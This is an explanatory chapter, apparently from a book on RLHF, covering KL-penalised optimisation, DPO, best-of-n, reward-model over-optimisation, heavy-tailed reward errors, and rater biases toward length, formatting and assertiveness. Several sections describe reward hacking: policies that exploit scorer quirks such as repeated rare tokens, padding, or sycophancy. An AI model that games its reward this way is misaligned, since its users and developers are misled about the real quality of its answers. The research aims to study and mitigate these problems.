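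Ideal training therefore reweights the answers the reference model already gives. Suppose the reference model answers the baker's question with the short answer half the time and the long answer the other half, and 60% of raters prefer the short one. After ideal training, the odds of the short answer are exp(0.41 / β), or 1.5^(1/β). At β = 0.2 the odds are about 7.6 to 1, so the ideal policy gives the short answer 88% of the time.

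If we set the long answer's score to zero, the objective at this point is 0.292. A policy that always gave the short answer would have a higher expected score but also a larger penalty, for an objective of 0.267. The unchanged reference model would have an objective of 0.203.

At β = 1 the policy would match the raters' 60 to 40 split, and at β = 0.1 it would give the short answer 98% of the time. The reward model represents the raters' preferences accurately in both cases. The small β turns a modest preference into a near-uniform output, so the 40% who wanted the long answer rarely get it.

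Real training only approximates this policy. PPO takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample of answers, and one network answers every prompt, so a change that suits one prompt also alters the answers to others. The percentages here show the direction of training and don't predict how a particular model will turn out.

### The same target without a reward model

Solving the formula for the score gives

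r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so Z cancels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this to train a policy on comparisons directly. Their loss for each comparison is

loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]).

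This is the reward model's loss from the previous section with β log(π / π_ref) in place of r. On comparisons that split 60 to 40 between the two bread answers, the loss is lowest when the implied reward gap is 0.41, which at β = 0.2 again gives odds of 7.6 to 1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore optimises towards the same policy as reinforcement learning, and any preference for longer answers in the comparisons affects that policy as much as before.

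Each DPO training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the implied scores rank the pair in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising text and answering in single-turn dialogue.

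The equivalence assumes the data show how raters split on each pair, but most real comparisons have only one label. If an answer wins the only comparison it appears in, the DPO loss keeps falling as that answer's odds grow, whatever the value of β. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the penalty applies directly to the answers the policy produces. IPO, a variant of DPO, replaces the loss with a squared error around a fixed gap, so widening the gap further no longer lowers the loss.

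### Which traits become more common

The ideal policy also gives an exact rule for what training does to any trait of the answers. Let g(y) be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if not, and write w(y) for the weight exp(r(y) / β). The share of the ideal policy's answers that have the trait is the reference model's average of g × w, divided by Z. Z is itself the reference model's average of w. Subtracting the original share therefore gives

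change in share = (average of g × w − average of g × average of w) / Z.

The expression in brackets is the covariance of g and w, so

change in share = Cov(g, exp(r / β)) / Z,

with all averages taken under the reference model. Since Z is positive, a trait becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the exponential of the score. Shapira and colleagues, who write β for what is 1/β here, derived the identity to explain sycophancy (a later section covers their experiments), but it holds equally for bold headings or a fondness for rhyme.

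A trait can covary with the reward even if it has no effect on the score. Suppose half the reference model's answers are complete, and that 80% of the complete answers but only 20% of the incomplete ones have headings. The reward model scores complete answers 1 point higher, regardless of headings. At β = 0.5, training raises the share of complete answers from 50% to 88% and the share with headings from 50% to 73%. Headings increase only because the reference model uses them more often in complete answers, but someone who saw only the trained model might conclude that raters like headings.

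For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the identity becomes

change in share = p₁ × p₀ × (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of the reference model's answers with and without the trait, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights in the two groups. The product p₁ × p₀ is largest at an even split and shrinks to zero as either share does. The table shows the effect when every answer with the trait scores 0.41 more than every answer without it.

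| Share under the reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 0.015% | 0.08% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 99% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.98% |

Training reweights responses the reference model already gives, so it cannot amplify a trait that the model always or never shows. A trait that raters mildly favour therefore grows most where the reference model sometimes showed it and sometimes didn't. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model that stays confident in its knowledge whatever the user believes would barely become more sycophantic.

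That inference holds for modest gaps. A trait found in 1% of answers that adds a full point to the score would reach 99.6% at β = 0.1, because its weight of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, outweighs its rarity. Repeated training can also make a rare trait common. If a developer trains at β = 0.2 and uses each result as the reference model for the next round, with the same score throughout, the 1% becomes 7% after one round, 37% after two and 82% after three.

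The direction of change can also depend on β. When β is large, the change is approximately Cov(g, r) / β, and only the average scores of the two groups matter. When β is small, the highest scores mostly determine the change. Suppose plain answers all score 1, while answers with headings score 0 nine times in ten and 3 the rest of the time, and the reference model uses headings half the time. Answers with headings then average 0.3, against 1 for plain answers. At β = 2, training reduces answers with headings to 45% of the output. At β = 0.2, it raises them to more than 99.9%, because the few that score 3 outweigh everything else. A developer who compared average scores before training would predict the wrong direction at β = 0.2.

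### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Let U(y) be the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than y. Answer y can come up in any of n positions, and the other n − 1 draws must not beat it, so the procedure returns y with probability n × π_ref(y) × U(y)ⁿ⁻¹. The rule for traits then becomes

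change in share = n × Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹).

The proof assumes that no two answers tie. Otherwise the formula describes the procedure exactly, with none of the idealisation that PPO needs.

U depends only on the order of the scores, so the size of the gap between them does not affect best-of-n. With the two bread answers and n = 4, best-of-n returns the long answer only if all four draws are long, so it returns the short one 94% of the time. That figure would be the same if raters favoured the short answer by only 51 to 49. Under the KL-penalised objective at β = 0.2, the same 51 to 49 lean would raise the short answer's share from 50% to only 55%.

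Rare traits are harder to amplify with best-of-n, which can multiply a trait's frequency by at most n. With 16 draws, a trait found in one answer in 10,000 can appear in at most 0.16% of the selected answers. The distance from the reference model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly, from 1.8 nats at n = 16 to 5.9 at n = 1,000. Researchers like to use best-of-n in experiments because they can set this distance exactly, without the complications of a training run.

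### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

These rules track the score but don't measure whether the answers improve. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his book, Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from the more familiar problem of overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, by the same measure. An over-optimised policy earns higher scores even on new prompts, but the score diverges from what users want. One of his examples is a policy that repeats rare tokens (fragments of text) because a quirk of the reward model gives them a high score.

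The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Plotting true quality against the amount of optimisation would have taken a great many human judgements, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" standard in place of raters. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels, and optimised a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

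The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (a − b × log d).

Gao and colleagues call the coefficients α and β, which a and b replace here because β already stands for the penalty weight. Each method has its own values of a and b. A larger a means that the gold score rises faster early on, and a larger b means that it stops rising sooner. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve bends more gently and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

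The team chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the results matched the curve's prediction.

If the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, noise can't explain why the curve turns down. Selecting for a high score selects partly for noise, but the real share of any gain stays fixed at the variance of quality divided by the total variance. With equal variances, half of each gain is real, so true quality keeps rising with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, a reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the range where that was true.

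Larger proxy reward models helped. In reinforcement learning, b fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while a hardly changed. More comparisons also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes through the same data did not improve the gold score, but one pass through four times as much data improved it substantially.

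A policy with 6 billion parameters began with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but it over-optimised by almost the same amount and peaked at almost the same distance. This is thin evidence because it comes from only two policy sizes, though it still counts against one of the remedies on Lambert's list, using a bigger policy.

In these experiments, raising the KL penalty increased the proxy score at a given distance from the starting policy but didn't change the gold score, so its effect was like stopping the run earlier. Lambert, however, writes that a higher penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that their finding may be sensitive to training settings, and one set of experiments with GPT-3-era models isn't enough to settle the question. Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further in KL than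 best-of-n did for the same gain, so KL figures are hard to compare across methods.

### Over-optimisation in direct methods

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third direct method, SLiC, at seven values of β. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries beat those in the dataset.

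Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference model. When the constraint on that distance was loose, the best policy often appeared a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, and the rest of the pass made it worse. Win rates fell less with IPO than with the other two methods, and the smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. The accuracy with which a policy's implied scores predicted the recorded choices was almost useless for predicting its win rate. Penalising length changed how win rate varied with distance from the reference model but did not remove the decline, so the policies had over-learned more than length.

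The cause probably differs from the one in reinforcement learning. The DPO loss constrains the policy only on the answers in the dataset, so a policy can fit those comparisons well while moving probability onto answers nobody has compared. The effect of model size also looks different here, but it can be reconciled with the 2022 result because in DPO one network is both the policy and the scorer. A larger policy is therefore also a larger scorer, and Gao and colleagues had found that larger scorers help.

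The researchers also fitted the 2022 reinforcement learning curve to the win rates, and it had half the error of a simple quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d did about as well, however, so the data support a rise and then a fall, but not the logarithm in particular. The win rates also reflect GPT-4's biases as a judge, which makes them a different kind of standard from either human ratings or a gold model.

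### When a few answers score enormously

The KL penalty is meant to keep a policy's outputs among those the reward model scores reliably. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that whether it can do so depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

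Suppose the score is true usefulness plus an error, and the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, if the reference model gives an answer scoring 1,000 one time in a million, a policy that gives it one time in a hundred, and is otherwise unchanged, raises its average score by about 10 for a penalty of only 0.08 nats. If probability falls in inverse proportion to the square of the score, an answer scoring a million has a chance of one in a trillion. Giving that answer once in 100,000 times also adds 10 points, for a penalty of about 0.00015 nats. The policy can therefore reach any average score with almost no penalty while being no more useful than the reference model. The sum Z in the formula for the ideal policy becomes infinite, so the formula no longer defines a policy.

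With light tails, such as those of a normal distribution, extreme scores are so rare that the penalty for seeking them outweighs the gain in score. If the errors are also independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises usefulness without bound. Kwa and colleagues also prove this, but think the errors probably aren't independent in practice. For instance, long answers may be both more useful and more overrated.

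They examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores looked mostly normal on 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a chat model, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have diverged from the chat model by 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03, a very small gain for that much divergence.

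So the disaster seems unlikely with reward models of that type, and a developer can rule it out by capping the score. But light-tailed scores don't strictly prove light-tailed errors, and two models are a narrow sample. The theorem is most useful for showing that a small KL divergence doesn't prove a policy is safe, since the policy can stay very close to the reference model on average and still do something terrible one time in a hundred.

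### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model training as choosing among answers whose true quality varies like independent draws from a normal distribution with spread σ. The best of 100 such draws lies on average 2.5σ above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so no method, however clever, can do better than find the best of those. With K for the permitted KL divergence, the gain in quality is at most

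σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is smaller, the developer has comparisons to spare. If K is larger, the extra distance can't raise the limit any further and only gives the policy more room to exploit mistakes in the score. The permitted distance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

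A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The researchers drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and selected among them both by best-of-n and by reweighting the pool with exp(r / β). The peak gold score grew in line with the square root of log M, with R² (the share of variation the curve explains) between 0.95 and 0.99. Curves proportional to M or to its square root fitted much worse. The pattern held when noise made a third of the labels differ from the gold model's ordering.

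Plain log M fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy, and slightly better when its labels were noisy, so the square-root form is less certain than the finding that growth is very slow. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a factor of 500, the square root of log M rises from 2.5 to 3.6.

The law has limited practical use because the researchers located each peak using the gold score, which a developer with only the proxy doesn't have. They also selected answers from a fixed pool and never trained a policy, so the law remains untested on PPO or DPO. It is also untested on human preferences.

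### Two errors and what the remedies reach

In the gold-model experiments, one reward model defines quality and another is trained to imitate it. This isolates score error, where the preference score wrongly predicts which answer raters would choose. It excludes rater error, where raters choose the answer that serves the goal less well. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

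Suppose 60% of raters share the baker's false premise that bread dough has to rise twice, and prefer an answer that repeats it to one that corrects it. A reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly scores the first answer 0.41 higher, and at β = 0.2 training raises that answer's share of outputs from 50% to 88%. Scores from a gold model that imitates the same raters would rise steadily. People can detect the raters' error only by checking the answers against something other than ratings, such as a book on baking.

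Most proposed remedies address score error. An ensemble trains several reward models and combines their scores, for example by taking the average or the lowest. Suppose five models give a string of repeated rare words the scores 4, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and all give a sound answer between 1 and 1.5. A policy trained against the first model alone would learn to produce the string, but the string's average score is 0.4 and its lowest is −2, both below the sound answer's. Mistakes that the models make separately tend to cancel out. Aouad and colleagues cite work from 2023 to 2025 in which ensembles and pessimistic scoring, which marks down uncertain answers, reduced the damage. Eisenstein and colleagues, whose paper is among those cited, state in its title that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. This is plausible because models trained on the same comparisons will share some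 mistakes.

An ensemble doesn't help with the bread premise. All five models were trained on ratings from people who believe in the second rise, so all five give a higher score to the answer that repeats the belief. Their scores differ little, and a method that uses agreement as a sign of safety will rank this answer among the safest.

Early stopping requires a signal that the peak has passed. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half, trained a policy against a reward model from one half, and watched the score from a reward model trained on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first score stopped carrying over to the second. A developer can use this check without a gold model, and it catches errors specific to one half of the data. But both halves came from the same raters, so an error common to both halves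 raises both scores.

Stopping early limits the harm from rater error, because a policy that has moved less has amplified the error less, but it limits the benefits of training in the same way. For the bread premise, the false answer becomes more common from the first step, so on this trait the policy is at its best before training begins.

Bayesian reward models try to represent what the data leave uncertain. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) represent each answer as a list of non-negative factors, most of them close to zero. The score is a weighted sum of these factors, with the same weights for every answer. The factors and weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers, and training favours explanations that use few factors. Duan and colleagues intend the model to ignore incidental cues such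 as length or phrasing, and to need only one large network where an ensemble needs several. They report substantially less over-optimisation and better results on unfamiliar data than strong alternatives.

The method still learns by predicting raters' choices. Its preference for few factors may remove length if length only predicts those choices by chance in a small dataset, but the model will tend to keep it if raters consistently choose longer answers. The uncertainty doesn't help much either, since it reflects noise and disagreement among raters, and a belief that most raters share produces little of either. The readable factors may be more useful, because a developer who recognised one of them as length could delete it, but the developer would then be using their own judgement about the goal to override the evidence from the comparisons.

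Collecting new comparisons during training lets the reward model be trained on the kinds of answers the policy currently gives. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that spreading the same distance d over k rounds adds b × d × log k to the gold score. This offsets the part of the loss caused by answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, but not the part caused by noise. New comparisons by the same raters also still reflect the same beliefs.

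A correction aimed at rater error has to come from outside the comparisons. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest one for an unwanted trait. The developer subtracts an amount λ from the score of every answer that shows the trait, with

λ = β × log(m₁ / m₀),

or zero if that is negative. In the bread example, λ is 0.41, exactly the lead that the raters' mistake created, and the false answer stays at 50%. Among all policies that do not make the trait more common, this one is closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce, so it gives up as little as possible of what else the raters taught. Calculating λ for every prompt would be too expensive, so the researchers also derive a version with a single λ for all prompts where the trait is unwanted.

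The proof concerns the ideal policy, and measuring how much the correction harms other qualities is left for later work. To apply the correction, the developer must first know which trait to subtract, and then needs a detector that can tell during training whether an answer shows it. Training may lead the policy to exploit the detector's errors, just as it exploits the reward model's.

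## What raters reward besides following the instruction

Researchers usually study which traits raters reward by choosing a trait, such as length or agreement with the user (the subject of the next section), and testing whether it predicts raters' choices. This approach misses traits that nobody thought to test. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025; published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues built a method that derives the list of traits from the raters' comparisons, and applied it to seven datasets.

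### From pairs of answers to a list of traits

The method starts with an embedding model, which turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers called an embedding. Similar texts get similar embeddings. Subtracting answer B's embedding from answer A's gives a list of numbers that represents how the two answers differ, but nobody can read it directly.

To make these differences readable, the researchers train a sparse autoencoder on them. This small neural network represents its input as a set of features, most of them zero, and is trained to reconstruct the input from those features alone. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to capture one recognisable kind of difference. The researchers allow 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive when answer A shows more of the trait and negative when answer B does.

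To name each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs for which the feature's value is especially high and writes a short description of what separates the answers, such as "uses emojis". A smaller language model then marks which answer in each of 300 other pairs fits the description better. The researchers drop any feature whose values don't correlate significantly with these marks.

The raters' choices enter only in the last step, a separate logistic regression for each feature:

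P(A preferred to B) = σ(a + b × z + c × ℓ).

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and a, b and c are fitted numbers. Answers with headings are usually longer, so including ℓ lets b capture what headings predict beyond length. The researchers then convert b into a change in win rate, which is the difference between how often an answer wins when it has more of the feature than its rival and how often it wins when it has less.

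In votes from Chatbot Arena, an answer with Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type) wins about 60% of the time against an otherwise evenly matched answer without it, a lead of 19 percentage points. The corresponding score gap is about 0.38. If a reward model learned exactly that gap, ideal training at β = 0.2 would raise the share of formatted answers from 50% to 87%.

Movva and colleagues measured how much of the predictable part of raters' choices these features capture. They used AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features averaged 0.672, and a reward model trained on the same comparisons averaged 0.766. They calculated that the features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing. The share was 93% on Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so most of what predicts choices in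 HH-RLHF is still unexplained.

The Arena figure doesn't mean that votes are nearly all about style. Some of the features concern substance, such as whether the answer is a refusal, and the reward model predicted Arena votes only moderately well (AUC 0.716). The researchers had also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions, where correctness would presumably have counted for more.

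Some evidence suggests that the descriptions match raters' own reasons. In one dataset, raters wrote short explanations of their choices, which the method never used. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the features active for that pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

### What a dataset can measure

The first two steps identify a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the ways its paired answers differ, without using the raters' choices. The regression then identifies the expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict which answer wins. If both answers to the baker's prompt run past 30 words, no rater can express a preference for keeping to the limit, however much they care about it.

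What raters reward depends on where the answers come from, as two of the datasets show. Raters for PRISM and for Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations with a model about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's came from a single model prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and they differed mainly in content, such as whether a travel tip favoured luxury or a small budget. A developer can check how the answers differ before paying for any labels.

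These data contain little direct evidence on instruction following. One Arena feature identifies answers that ignore a request for a single word, such as "Yes" or "No". It was active in about 1% of pairs, and breaking the instruction was associated with a win rate 2 points higher, a difference too small and based on too few pairs to mean much. In the preference data for Tülu 3, leaving out a requested one-word label and adding other content was associated with a win rate 11 points lower, but that feature was active in only 3% of pairs. A reward model trained on either dataset would get few examples of an answer losing because it broke such an instruction.

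### Preferences that reverse

The expressed preferences differ widely between datasets. The table gives some of the larger effects in percentage points of win rate, with length held constant. Each dataset has its own features, so the sizes are only roughly comparable across rows.

| Dataset | Whose choices | Wins more often | Wins less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | Markdown formatting, +19 | Refusing, −31; cautious, noncommittal framing, −21 |
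| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's raters | Advice instead of a clarifying question, +7 | Uncertainty or deflection, −14; engaging with violent or illegal requests, −14 |
| PRISM | Raters discussing contentious topics | Neutral, formal tone, +9 | Declining to give opinions, −14 |
| Community Alignment | Raters given the same task as PRISM's | Concrete steps instead of advice on mindset, +17 | Prose instead of lists, −48; mentioning sustainability, −34 |
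| Reddit | Upvotes on people's comments | A definitive answer, +8; slang or informality, +7 | A brief reply without substance, −12 |

Movva and colleagues compared datasets on the same dozen general traits. A language model marked which answer in a pair showed more of each trait, for 10,000 pairs per dataset. Several traits raised an answer's win rate in some datasets and lowered it in others. Flippant jokes, for example, raised it on Reddit and Arena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. Arena users strongly preferred an informal tone, which PRISM's raters disliked more than any other trait.

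Developers often mix such datasets to train one model. The reward model's training data then contains contradictory judgments about jokes or refusals, with nothing to indicate which group of people made each one. This is the hidden context problem again, except that the hidden context is the source of the data instead of a rater's income or instructions.

In HH-RLHF, answers that ended with a generic question such as "Anything else?" also had a win rate 8 points higher. The 150-word answer about bread had a similar ending, the offer of a recipe that the baker hadn't asked for.

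### Correlation and a test by relabelling

Movva and colleagues point out that none of these figures shows that a trait caused a rater's choice. The regression controls for length but little else. Arena's pairs come from different models, so if strong models use more headings, some of the 19 points may be due to better content rather than the headings. The researchers also note that a model can learn a trait whether or not it caused the choice, because a reward model learns from the same correlations.

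The 34-point penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment probably reflects raters' dislike of irrelevant lectures. In one example, a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer told them to rent or buy second-hand for the planet's sake. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because most of the raters were of the political centre or left. But a reward model could still learn a general aversion to the subject and apply it to a question about cutting a household's emissions.

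Relabelling gives firmer evidence of how certain votes affect a reward model. The largest effect on Arena was the 31-point penalty for refusing. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one answer typically refused a toxic request while the other fulfilled it, and users overwhelmingly chose the second. The researchers reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs with the most extreme values. These pairs came from releases that contained about 240,000 comparisons before filtering. The researchers then trained reward models with and without the change.

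Reversing the labels on this small, identifiable group of votes raised the reward model's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models, from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on the rest of the test, including maths and instruction following, stayed within the margin of error. Training on the original votes had therefore made the reward model prefer unsafe answers much more often than chance. The experiment didn't train a chatbot against the reward model. Reversing the labels also replaced the users' judgement with the researchers', which is easy to defend for toxic requests and harder for milder ones.

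### Length under controlled conditions

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when training rewards only length, which regression can't show even when it holds length constant. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of comparisons: people's choices between long answers to general questions (WebGPT), technical answers ranked by upvotes (Stack), and dialogue with answers that a model was prompted to make "better" or "worse" (RLCD).

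Training made answers longer on all three datasets (WebGPT, RLCD and Stack), and on WebGPT the average rose from 100 tokens to 230. To see how much of the rise in score came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. If training raised scores only by making answers longer, scores within each band would stay the same. Improvement within bands accounted for 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

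The 2% for WebGPT should be read with caution, because answers grew so much during training that few length bands contained many from both before and after. A stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, and the share was then 15%. Stack's higher figure also has a simple explanation, since its answers started near the maximum length and couldn't grow much.

The researchers then discarded the learned reward model and used this score instead:

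score = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

which is highest when an answer hits a target length L (156 tokens for WebGPT). The table shows how often each method's answers beat those of the starting model, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length score | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
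| PPO with the length score, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A score that contains no information about quality did about as well as one learned from thousands of comparisons. The judges were language models simulating raters, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these may also favour length. The result therefore gives reason to doubt the evaluation as well as the reward models.

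Length alone did not make answers win, however. On WebGPT, the length score produced answers of 118 tokens that won 56% of the time, while choosing the longest of eight answers gave 141 tokens and won only 48%. Without the KL penalty, answers were longer but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages padding and repetition, so the easiest way for the policy to reach the target length is to add description. If so, the length score worked partly because more words usually meant more content when the policy was kept close to ordinary writing.

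The raters' preference for longer answers was modest. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the recorded choice in 55.7% of WebGPT comparisons, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. The reward models exaggerated this preference. The team tried balancing the data by discarding comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack, the model trained on balanced data gave answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and they beat those of standard PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance, so it had little left to learn once length was removed. On RLCD, the model trained on balanced data lost to standard PPO.

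### Confidence that hides mistakes

A rater can easily see how long an answer is, but checking whether it is true takes work. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects how raters judge its accuracy, using news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

In one experiment, one group of crowdworkers marked answers for ten types of error, while another group rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors and misreporting of the source text lowered it much less.

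For the main experiment, the researchers added hidden instructions to the prompts. One was to respond cautiously and with uncertainty, another was to respond authoritatively and persuasively, and two more varied the complexity of the language. Crowdworkers marked errors without seeing these instructions. To estimate the true error rate, the researchers carefully checked 300 answers for each error type themselves.

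Crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the answer was assertive. They found more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. These comparisons exclude refusals, which the instruction to be cautious had raised from 3.5% to 24%.

The correlation between assertiveness and rated quality was 0.68. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that causation could run in either direction, because a good answer may sound more assured. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is better evidence, since it shows raters making mistakes about facts. It is still imperfect because the researchers who supplied the "true" error rates also proposed the hypothesis, and they don't claim to be unbiased.

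The evidence that RLHF then makes models more assertive is weaker. At the same rated quality, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, which learned from preference scores without reinforcement learning on its own answers. The two models differ in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary.

Hosking and colleagues' first experiment also bears on the yes-or-no questions InstructGPT's raters used to judge instruction following separately from preference. The experiment included answers to a different prompt. Raters marked these as less factual, although the guidelines told them to judge facts regardless of the request, so a bad general impression had affected a specific judgement. But the raters didn't wrongly penalise the same answers for breaking format or length requirements, which suggests that checks of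 explicit constraints are less prone to this problem than checks of fact.

### Objectives written into the guidelines

Some of what raters reward comes from their instructions. InstructGPT sometimes hedged when asked a simple question, replying that there was no one answer and listing several, even when the context made one fairly clear. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning a readiness to admit uncertainty. Raters may then have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model would have learned to score such answers higher.

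The InstructGPT paper didn't test whether the instruction led raters to favour hedging. Testing that would have required collecting new labels under different instructions and training again. But when Hosking and colleagues let raters use any criteria they liked, cautious answers got the lowest ratings, and HH-RLHF's raters also marked uncertainty down. So if InstructGPT's raters favoured hedging, the instruction is a likelier source than their own taste.

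Ouyang and colleagues also ranked the aims in their guidelines, putting helpfulness first for the training data and truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluations. In the evaluations, raters were still to prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was in a high-stakes field such as medicine or law. For borderline cases, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

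A rater whose tastes stay the same can record different choices under different guidelines. Suppose the rater compares the 29-word answer about bread with a 45-word answer explaining that many loaves rise only once. The longer answer breaks the word limit but corrects the baker's mistake. If helpfulness comes first, a rater who takes the limit seriously has good reason to pick the short answer. If truthfulness comes first, the longer answer should usually win, and the evaluation guidelines state that an answer should refute a false premise. But if the rater decides that the mistake is slight, the stakes are low and the limit matters a great deal, the exception would favour the short answer.

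The evaluation guidelines also define "helpful" partly by criteria that go beyond the wording of the prompt. Raters were to favour clear language, mark down overly long or rambling answers, and reward answers to the question the user meant to ask, even if the user had asked it badly. These rules are sensible, but they also mean that a preference for brevity, or for reading past the literal request, can come from the developer and still be recorded as a human preference.

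### Tuning towards votes

Votes on Chatbot Arena also determine the rankings on its leaderboard, which many people use to compare models, so developers have a reason to train their models to win votes.

A leaderboard can correct for style by adding a term for it to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B + w × (style_A − style_B)).

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, and the style term covers answer length and the use of headings, lists and bold type. The fit estimates the weights w from all the votes. Suppose a model beats a rival 60% of the time, a gap of 0.41 in log-odds, and its longer, more heavily formatted answers account for 0.3 of that. With style held equal, the remaining 0.11 predicts a win rate of 53%.

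The adjustment covers only the traits somebody chose to measure, so humour, warmth and emojis still affect the model's estimated strength. It may also overcorrect for length, since an answer can be longer because it covers more of the question.

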